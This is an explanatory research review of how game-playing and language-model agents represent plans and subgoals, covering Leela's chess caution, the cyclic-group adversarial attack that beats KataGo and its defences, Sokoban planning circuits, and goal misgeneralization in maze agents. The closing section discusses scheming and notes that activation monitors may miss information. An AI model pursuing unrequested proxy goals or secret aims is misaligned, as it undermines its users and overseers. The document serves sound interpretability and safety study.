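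Leela's policy head learns to imitate a search, so training could still have required the quiet moves if the search also gave them the most visits or divided its visits evenly. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search with its original settings on every forgotten puzzle. The search usually stopped after several hundred visits. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the solution, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

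If these positions had occurred in training, they would therefore have pushed the policy head strongly towards the sacrifice. Layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3% of the solved ones. The last layer usually improves the policy, but makes it worse in these unusual positions. The researchers think that such positions most likely never occurred in training, and that Leela carried over a preference from more ordinary ones. Such a preference closely fits the definition of a heuristic.

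### Sacrifices that Leela still plays

The forgotten puzzles show Leela's caution only in positions where it was a mistake. They exclude positions in which a middle layer favours a sacrifice that fails and the final layer correctly chooses a safer move. Puzzles in general are biased against caution, because the winning move is often a sacrifice or an attack. A network that gave up safety whenever it evaluated the riskier move as winning would also produce forgotten puzzles if its evaluations were sometimes wrong.

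In the general set, a sacrifice occurs in 26% of the puzzles Leela solves and 57% of those it forgets. Judging by the steering figures, the set contains about 8,860 solved puzzles and 450 forgotten ones. Leela therefore solves roughly 2,300 puzzles with sacrifices and forgets about 255, a ratio of about nine to one. A fixed rule against giving up material can explain this only if other rules, or look-ahead, usually outweigh it.

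The late layers can also correct reckless play without blocking a sound sacrifice. In the solved puzzle used earlier to illustrate the logit lens, layer 9 gives 49% to a queen check that loses the queen for nothing and 19% to a knight sacrifice that forces checkmate. The final output gives the queen check 0.3% and the knight sacrifice 87.5%. Leela's caution therefore depends to some extent on the position, but the forgotten puzzles show that it doesn't reliably depend on whether caution still helps to win.

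Researchers could measure this dependence using the altered boards from the patching experiments, where a small change makes the solution worse. They could apply the same steering to the original and altered versions of each puzzle. If Leela then played the sacrifice about as often when the sacrifice failed as when it won, the steering would mostly be encouraging attacks, and the gains on puzzles would reflect how people choose puzzles. If Leela played the sacrifice mainly when it won, that would be stronger evidence that caution had been suppressing a calculated solution.

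### Where the override happens

The causal experiments used a single network. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but didn't test whether caution causes them there. Even in the main network, they don't know how the override works. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution is still the top move after the final layer's attention part, so the last feed-forward part must displace it. That part handles each square separately, so it must use information that earlier parts of the network have gathered. The sparse features that Lin and colleagues found in Leela could help identify what it responds to. Their case of a pawn that kept Leela from giving checkmate may be related, but it concerns one position.

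In the complete program, search corrects most of these mistakes. The table shows how often Leela plays the solution's first move in forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions the search may examine. The second row uses the policy from layer 13 instead of the final policy.

| Policy | 1 position | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
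| Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The final layer favors safe moves, which lowers the probability it assigns to the winning move. Because this probability guides the search's early visits, the program needs more search to find the win. With enough search, it plays the riskier winning move even in positions where its network alone would play safe.

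## Adversarial play against Go networks

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela plays safe and misses a win. Go programs can make the opposite mistake and lose a won game because they don't protect a large group of stones. If a Go network pursued the survival of its groups as a means to winning, it should act to save a group it needs when that group is about to die. Researchers can create this situation repeatedly by training an adversary, an opponent that learns to exploit a particular program.

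### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo. This adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's policy network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It faced increasingly strong opponents, from an early version of KataGo without search to the latest version with 131,072 search visits per move.

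The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers stopped this with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. They then trained a second adversary against the protected program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and this adversary learned the cyclic-group attack.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
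|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing rule in the first two rows but not in the last two. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary plays like a beginner, and a team member who was new to Go beat it.

### The capture of a ring

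In a typical game, KataGo plays Black and the attack develops as follows:

1. White plays poor opening moves, and KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10.
2. From move 20, White builds a small group that a player would normally consider dead. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that loops round and connects to itself.
3. From move 74, White slowly surrounds this ring from the outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, but it plays elsewhere.
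4. At move 189, White closes the last escape. KataGo can no longer save the ring, and its loss decides the game.

For most of such a game, KataGo predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win. That confidence often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises other players to start filling the ring's liberties even if they seem certain to lose the race, because the program will play elsewhere instead of defending the group. It often plays the kind of slack moves that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played when far ahead.

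More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. Pelrine's team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in five of these positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The team also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five after a billion visits.

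### Changing one stone

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical boards to find out what KataGo gets wrong. In one pair, from a real game, White is certain to capture Black's ring. Changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring but changes the score by at most one point. Every group keeps the same liberties and fate, and the best next moves stay the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluate the two boards very differently.

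The researchers then compared the network's activations on the two boards, without search. KataGo's activations are divided into channels, like Leela Zero's. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels differed across the whole board, while earlier layers had no comparable differences. The same channels also differed in a second pair of boards with a doomed ring and, more faintly, in a pair where the ring was safe. When the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone, the channels showed no unusual difference.

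On a board with a ring, the activations of a KataGo version trained on such positions differed from those of an earlier version mainly in these same channels. The channels therefore seem to respond to closed rings, or to the judgement of safety that a ring distorts. But the researchers only compared activations and didn't change them, so the results don't show that the channels cause the mistake. Smaller differences began several layers earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that the problem may start there.

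In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests that the network effectively walks along a group in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would keep going and count the same liberties repeatedly. If a ring has five liberties and the stones attacking it have seven, the ring will lose the race, but a network that counts the ring's liberties twice gets ten and judges it safe. Wu estimates that the method works on more than 99.9% of positions from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

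Like Leela Zero's ladder channel, this would be a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. The one-stone comparison supports the general idea, since KataGo's evaluation depends on a loop that makes almost no difference to the game. It doesn't show that the network counts liberties in this particular way.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's problem may not be only that it had rarely seen rings, because training on more examples did not fully fix it. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with the attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, down from 100%. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

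Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first of the other two, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play.

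| Defended network | Attack | Adversary's win rate, with the defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by the final adversary in the series | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
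| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly offers two stones as if it could capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

With at least a little search, the networks in the nine-round series usually beat every adversary they had already met. They remained vulnerable to rings that differed in size or position, or that had a different group inside. People find these variations subtle and can defend against all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring. The defensive training also weakened the final network in ordinary play, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

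The transformer's losses show that convolution alone can't explain the weakness. Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the attack's estimated probability of success was 23.91% for the mixed network and 70.44% for their purely convolutional one. However, existing games are an easier test than an adversary trained against the new network.

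In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because fights between groups can combine in too many ways for the training examples to cover. KataGo has also changed since Tseng and colleagues' tests. Its training page lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and the analysis service AI Sensei has since adopted a KataGo transformer that it says misreads complicated fights less often. Neither source reports results against cyclic attacks, so it is unclear how well a newly trained adversary would do against these networks.

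### A missing aim or a mistaken belief

One reading of the attack is that KataGo has no aim of keeping its groups alive. On this reading, its network estimates a group's safety from patterns, and the estimate affects the predicted result and the choice of move. In ordinary positions, the program saves endangered groups because it rates other moves lower. When a group forms a ring, the safety estimate is wrong, so the program does not rate a rescuing move above the others.

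On another reading, the network does pursue the survival of groups that it needs, but its internal estimate wrongly rates the ring as already safe. The aim of keeping the ring alive would then give KataGo no reason to move there. Similarly, someone who stays in a burning building may want to live but not know about the fire.

There is strong evidence that KataGo misjudges these positions. It predicts a near-certain win while its ring of stones is in danger, and its evaluation changes when the ring is broken. Both readings include this mistake, but they differ on whether the network also has an aim that it would act on if it judged the position correctly. The games rarely show which reading is right because KataGo's evaluation usually reflects the danger only when the ring can no longer be saved.

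An agent can pursue a real aim using beliefs it forms by crude rules, so KataGo's crude method of judging safety does not count against its having such an aim. Wu points out that people also misjudge some looped groups at first, because a common rule for recognising false eyes fails on them. People usually learn the exception after a few examples, while KataGo needs many. This shows a difference in how they learn about safety, not in whether they aim to keep their groups alive.

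Successful defence would not show that the network aims to save the group either. KataGo often plays a rescuing move when its search finds the capture, but a program that only compares value estimates would do the same. Wang and colleagues also found that an early version of KataGo resisted some attacks that beat later versions. It made many defensive moves when far ahead, including unnecessary ones, and some happened to save the group. The researchers compare this with human beginners, who often defend because they can't tell whether they need to. A network with this kind of heuristic can therefore save a group that a stronger network loses, even if it doesn't detect the threat.

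The attack shows that KataGo doesn't both aim to save the groups it needs and reliably detect when they are in danger. It also shows that KataGo doesn't follow a fixed rule of reinforcing every large group that the opponent has surrounded.

### Measuring the judgement and the aim separately

A better test would correct the network's judgement while a rescue is still possible. The published one-stone comparisons won't work for this, because the rings in them were already lost or safe. Researchers could instead use the positions where KataGo had its last chance to win. Each would need to be paired with a second board where the ring is broken but the danger and the rescuing move are the same.

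KataGo predicts who will own each point, and its values for the ring's stones could help researchers tell whether it predicts that the ring will survive. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* measures how these predictions respond to small changes on the board. The resulting profile of a game stayed much the same when the amount of search varied tenfold, which suggests that such measurements can be fairly stable.

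Researchers could then run the network without search on the board with the intact ring and patch in the layer 26 channels from the board with the broken ring. If the ownership output then predicted that the ring would die, and the policy head switched to the rescuing move, the mistaken judgement would explain why KataGo had not defended the ring. If the ownership prediction changed but the policy head still favoured a move elsewhere, that would be evidence that no aim of saving the ring guided its choice. If the patch did not change the prediction, the researchers would have to look for the judgement elsewhere in the network.

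Even a switch to the rescuing move could come from a heuristic for saving endangered groups. To find evidence of an aim, researchers could adapt the ablation test for a subgoal of keeping a rook. They would remove any representation of the ring being safe after the move. If KataGo was aiming to keep the ring safe, several kinds of rescue should become less likely, such as capturing the inner group or connecting the ring to another group, but the ownership output should still predict that the ring would die if KataGo played elsewhere.

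## Planning and subgoals in puzzle and grid-world agents

In a puzzle game, the targets and obstacles change from level to level, so researchers can move a target or add a wall and check whether the network's internal plans change too. They can't similarly change what counts as winning for a chess network. The most detailed work of this kind is on the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Sokoban and a recurrent agent

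In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small grid and has to push every box onto a target square. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets, and any box can go on any target.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to play Sokoban by trial and error. The network receives 10 points for completing a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and 0.01 points per time step. It has no search program and no built-in model of the rules.

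The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one move to the next as a memory. The version that later researchers studied has three layers, each with 32 board-sized channels. Before each move, it runs through all the layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

After a billion time steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, which gave it more computation without changing the board, it solved about 5% more of them.

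Guez and colleagues count this sort of behaviour as planning, whatever mechanism produces it. Complex heuristics might also produce some of it, so later researchers looked for plans inside the network.

### Reading a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy of the agent and defined two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can be "never". The researchers could label the squares only after each level ended, because the labels depend on what the agent does later. Unlike the mate-threat probe in chess, these probes predict what the agent itself will do.

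Each probe reads only one layer's 32 activations for one square. The probes did much better than similar probes trained on the board itself. Adding the activations of the surrounding squares helped very little, so the network seems to store the next push from a square in that square's activations.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop tick by tick. Some grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several can grow at once.

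The network also revises its routes. In one level, its first route takes a box down a short corridor, where the box would cut the agent off from another box and target. A longer route that avoids the corridor soon replaces it. In another level, the network first routes two boxes to the same target. One of these boxes can't reach any other target, and after a few ticks the network reroutes the other box. The researchers designed these levels by hand and chose the examples, so the examples show that the network can revise its routes but not how often it does.

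Averages over 1,000 levels support the same account. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra ticks. The agent also began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probes began to work well.

### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues then changed the plan to see whether the agent would follow it. To make the network represent "the box will go right from here", they added the probe's weights for that answer, w, to the activations g at the box's square:

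g′ = g + w

In 200 levels, the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes. In another 200, a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares along the short route and one direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

The interventions worked best in the third layer, where they redirected the agent's own path in 98.8% of cases and a box's route in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. The random result for the agent's path varied widely between sets of directions, so disrupting the short path may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. This explanation is less likely for boxes. The interventions specified only the start of the long route, and in the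 paper's examples, the network completed it.

These levels were simple and designed for the experiment. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar agent on difficult standard levels, using a more precise method to change its activations. They also trained probes to predict the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill. The table gives each probe's F1 score and the share of interventions that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. In the last column, an intervention counts as successful if any of the possible alternatives worked.

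| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average success | Success with any alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Box directions had by far the largest effect on behaviour. The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but changing the activations it read made little difference.

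The agent tended not to follow a changed direction if the push would obviously have made the level unsolvable. When the researchers stopped steering it toward a poor plan, it usually found a better one and followed it. Both results suggest that the network keeps recomputing its plan from the board, although the researchers point out that they changed only one square and left contradictory information on the others.

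### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of how the network computes these plans. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means a box there will later move right. Researchers can therefore read much of the plan from these path channels without training a probe.

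To test what the channels do, the researchers set their previous activations to zero at each step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

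The network's convolutions extend routes using small grids of weights called kernels. Some kernels extend a route by one square in the same direction, and weaker ones make it turn. Some work forward from a box, and others work backward from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop routes from spreading into those squares.

Negative activations can also prune a route that has already grown. In one large level, a route growing backward from the target reaches a junction and continues straight because the straight kernels are stronger. It later turns and hits a wall. The negative activation there spreads back along the route towards the junction, and the route then grows along the other branch to the box. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned to push the box through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented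 pruning in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 48.9% for those that store imminent ones.

### One box from start to target

In one of Taufeeque and colleagues' examples, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network handles it as follows:

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate the first few squares of both routes, starting from each end.
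2. The extension kernels lengthen the routes until they meet. Signals from the target keep them from running past it.
3. "Down" and "right" are now about equally active on the box's square. Each inhibits the other, and the weights slightly favour "down", so "right" fades there by the end of the second time step. The extension kernels then strengthen the rest of the route that begins with "down".
4. The channels for the agent's movements copy the box's route, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand above the box to push it down. They also find the agent a path to that square.
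5. Other channels pick out the agent's next move from this plan, and the output layers select it.
6. After a push, the box appears on a new square, and the network removes the completed part of the route. This continues until the box is on the target.

The competition in the third step selects one route. In a similar level, both routes stayed active after the researchers cut the connections between "down" and "right".

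However, the network doesn't compare the lengths of the routes. The researchers loaded two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one, even though its training penalised every extra step. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter. It normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, so the strong preference for efficiency in its behaviour comes from the speed at which activations spread.

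Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, and interpret the strength of a path channel as the value of a move. This stretches the definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization", which requires an explicitly represented objective. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for a value attached to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by comparing the predicted values of plans. Their later work shows that routes compete and the one with the strongest activation wins, but that route doesn't always have the best predicted result.

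The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They still can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan.

### Whether "this box goes there" is a subgoal

A Sokoban plan is the best candidate researchers have found for an instrumental subgoal inside a game-playing network. How well it meets the five tests depends partly on whether we treat a box's route or its destination as the subgoal.

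The arrows that can be read out from the network describe future pushes, and following them shows which target a box will reach. There is less evidence that the network represents the goal of getting a particular box onto a particular target separately from the route. The probe for the next target was the least accurate of the four, and interventions with it rarely worked.

The evidence that the network uses the route is stronger than the comparable evidence from chess. When researchers wrote the beginning of a different route into the network, the agent followed that route, whereas nobody has redirected Leela towards a different future move.

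The network can also change its route while keeping the same target. Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and in their examples the network found another way to the target. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network took it in some levels and kept its old route in others. A fixed rule such as "push this box right" couldn't produce these detours. The kernels are simple local rules, but together they produce routes that depend on the whole layout.

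It is harder to say whether the aim depends on the final goal. The routes change to match when a target is moved, but the final goal is still to have every box on a target, so this resembles moving the rat's water. Like a chess network, the agent has no input that could specify another way to win.

The rewards complicate the question further. The agent earns a point for each box on a target even if it never finishes the level, so a box on a target is partly a goal in its own right. These points make little difference in completed levels, since all four boxes end up on targets whatever the order. They matter more when the agent can't finish, because it still gains from placing as many boxes as possible.

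Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the most direct push is a mistake. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target, but the target is at the entrance to a corridor with another box and target at its far end, so this push blocks the corridor. At first, the network plans to make the push. Given time, it extends a path backward from the far end of the corridor, and once the path reaches the entrance, the plan changes to moving the first box out of the way. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed to stand still for three steps to solve at least half when it was 14 squares long.

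This experiment is good evidence on whether the network drops an aim that has stopped helping. The network gives up an immediate reward when its plan shows that the push would block the rest of the level. Without enough time to compute, it makes the push and fails, possibly because it hasn't found the problem yet. The experiment separates the aim from the judgement behind it better than the cyclic-group attack on KataGo does, because more computation corrects the judgement and the behaviour follows. It doesn't show that the network evaluates how the push affects winning, though. The two plans require the entrance square for different purposes, and the network might settle the conflict locally, as it does when "down" and "right" compete on a box's square.

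Another experiment is evidence that the network's plans don't depend strictly on being useful. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some levels, so nothing could move the boxes. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the routes later disappeared for unknown reasons. Bush and colleagues see this as evidence of a general planning process. It also suggests that boxes and targets start the process automatically, whether or not a plan could help to win.

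A box's route passes the tests of content, use and different means, and partly passes the test of being dropped when it stops helping. Whether it depends on the final goal is largely untested. This supports calling the route a subgoal in a limited sense. The network computes a route for a box in a particular level and acts on it, but it may do so in every level with boxes and targets, whatever the final goal is.

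### Subgoals learned from other agents

A network can also represent subgoals without being rewarded for reaching them. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models, which predict the next item in a series, on records of agents' behaviour. The agents had to visit coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls. Some moved around a grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The records contained what each agent observed and did, but no rewards or descriptions of its task.

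In the grid, linear probes could decode the agent's current subgoal from the model's activations. They assigned higher probability to the correct subgoal as more of the agent's moves were available, and worked well from about the fourth of six layers on. This makes sense for a model trained to predict moves, since where an agent is heading helps predict its next step.

The researchers also trained a small linear change to the activations for each subgoal:

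h′ = h + U·h

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, and U is a matrix trained to make the model head for one subgoal. Switching between these matrices in the right order let the model complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than it had seen. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network. Their success shows that the model had learned how to reach each place and that a simple change can select where it goes. This is weaker evidence that the model normally selects a subgoal through the representation that the probes read, because the researchers trained the matrices specifically to produce the behaviour.

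The subgoals belong to the demonstrators. The designers chose the order of the locations, the demonstrating agents followed it, and the model learned to infer it. Someone watching a chess game may likewise recognise that White is trying to trap the queen without wanting White to win. The model's representation meets the test of content, and the steering results are relevant to whether the model uses it, but the subgoals it represents are not steps toward a final goal of its own.

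Kobayashi and colleagues then added a second network that learned, without labels, which changes to apply and when to switch between them. They trained it further with rewards for completing whole tasks. The combined system's choice of subgoals does depend on a final reward, so this system would be better for testing whether a subgoal loses its influence when it stops helping.

### Keys that the agent doesn't need

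*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that keeps pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests and picks up any key it reaches. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only thing that earns the agent a reward.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key let the agent open one more chest and was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, and fetching them delayed the remaining rewards. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even got stuck trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

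Langosco and colleagues call the keys an instrumental goal that the agent has learned as its objective. In the terms used for chess, collecting keys isn't an instrumental subgoal for this agent, because it keeps collecting them when they no longer help. The behaviour is consistent with either a proxy goal, where the agent finds its way to keys for their own sake, or a heuristic that favours moving towards any visible key. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys because collecting them gave it more frequent guidance than opening chests, and the two went together in training.

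The key-collecting agent never encountered mazes with more keys than it needed during training, whereas a chess network encounters winning sacrifices in self-play. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent learned to run to the right end of the level, where the coin always was during training, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

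*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more systematic remedy, which is to concentrate training on levels with high regret. Regret is the difference between the most reward an agent could have got in a level and the reward it did get. This training should include more levels in which pursuing a proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. In the paper's grid worlds, such methods were more robust than training on randomly generated levels, though they didn't always find the policy that is best in theory.

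The coin game also shows that an agent's value estimate and its choice of moves can favour different positions. The value estimate was highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no clear effect on the estimate. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall, leaving the position with the highest estimate. Leela's policy and value heads differ in a similar way on forgotten puzzles.

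These experiments examined behaviour and value estimates, but later researchers looked inside related agents. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines an agent with the same problem and finds channels in its last convolutional layer that each represent a direction to move. When the cheese is near the top right corner, these directions lead to the cheese. When it is farther away, they often lead to the corner instead, so the mistake is already present in these channels.

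*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that earlier researchers had also found channels that track the cheese in a maze agent, and could redirect the agent by ablating some of them. The post extends this approach to Heist, the game from which Langosco and colleagues adapted their keys-and-chests environment. In Heist, the agent needs up to three keys, in a fixed order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Every key helps the agent reach the gem, so it would be hard to distinguish an agent that values keys for themselves from one that collects them only to get the gem.

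Mazes with spare keys would make it easier to tell whether an agent treats collecting keys as an instrumental subgoal or has a proxy goal or heuristic. *Searching for Goals* describes training linear probes for an agent's possible goals and instrumental goals, with the aim of using them for steering. Researchers could train such a probe for "the agent will collect this key" and track its output as the agent collects keys. If the keys are an instrumental subgoal, the representation should weaken or stop affecting the agent's moves once the agent has enough keys for all the remaining chests. If it stays strong and still leads the agent to the spare keys, the agent has a proxy goal or a heuristic. To distinguish between these two, researchers could block the usual path to a spare key and see whether the same representation leads the agent to it by another route.

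## What the game studies imply for detecting instrumental reasoning in general agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that write software and carry out long tasks for users. Safety researchers want to know whether such an agent pursues intermediate aims that its user never asked for. One concern is scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal.

Games give researchers three things they usually lack when studying general agents. In chess, the rules define the final goal, Stockfish can compute concepts such as king safety, and puzzles have known correct moves. A general agent's final goal may come from its instructions, its training or both. Researchers have no formula for computing whether an agent is "keeping its access to a server", and many tasks have several good next steps.

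Researchers can give a language model a new goal in words, which they can't do with Leela. They can therefore try the third of the five tests, which checks whether an aim depends on the final goal.

### A key with and without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment similar to the one with keys and chests in mazes. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and in density from open floors to dense mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger and denser grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

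The researchers then added a key.

| Grid | Runs in which the model took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and the key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| There are two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| There are the same two paths but no key | – | 75.5% |

The model took the key far less often when it was useless, as one would expect if collecting it were an instrumental subgoal. In the grids with no door, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal, but when it did make a wrong move, it moved towards the useless key 75% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't always suppress this association. Such an association would be a heuristic, though it seems to have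 been weaker than the habit of the agent trained on keys and chests, which routinely collected keys it couldn't use.

In the grids with two paths, a model with no preference would take the key about half the time, so the observed rate of 67.3% also suggests an attraction to the key. The success rate was lower with the key, but the difference is too small to interpret from only 100 pairs of trials.

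They also trained probes on the model's activations, but only for grids without keys. A small neural network probe identified what was on a given square with about 70% accuracy. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average. A linear probe reached only 39.1% accuracy in the 11-by-11 grids.

The decoded map helps to separate the model's aim from the judgement behind it, which is difficult in the cyclic-group attack on KataGo. If the model goes the wrong way because it has misplaced the goal, its move should still be right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves were right on that map. But in an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a slightly blurred map can easily make a wrong move look right. The share was 88.4% in fairly open grids and 37.4% in the densest mazes.

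Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right in 41.5% of cases from activations recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning, and in 66.5% from those recorded afterwards. For longer plans, the earlier activations were better. From them, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, because a route through a grid often continues in the same direction.

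The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a similar change in a model that decides whether to intervene. A probe's accuracy at identifying which of five types of intervention a situation called for fell from 50.6% before the reasoning to 33.5% after it, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. A monitor that reads activations only right before an agent acts may therefore miss information that was readable earlier.

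The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B uses the information the probes decode is weak. In preliminary patching experiments, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The key experiments therefore show behaviour that resembles an instrumental subgoal, but nobody has located such a subgoal inside the model.

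### Planning ahead in text

Other researchers have found plans inside language models by studying much simpler tasks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

One task is to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that will write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Of the five Qwen-3 models in the study, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. Sparse features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes. The model's representation of the later word therefore influences the step that leads to it, though that step is only one word long.

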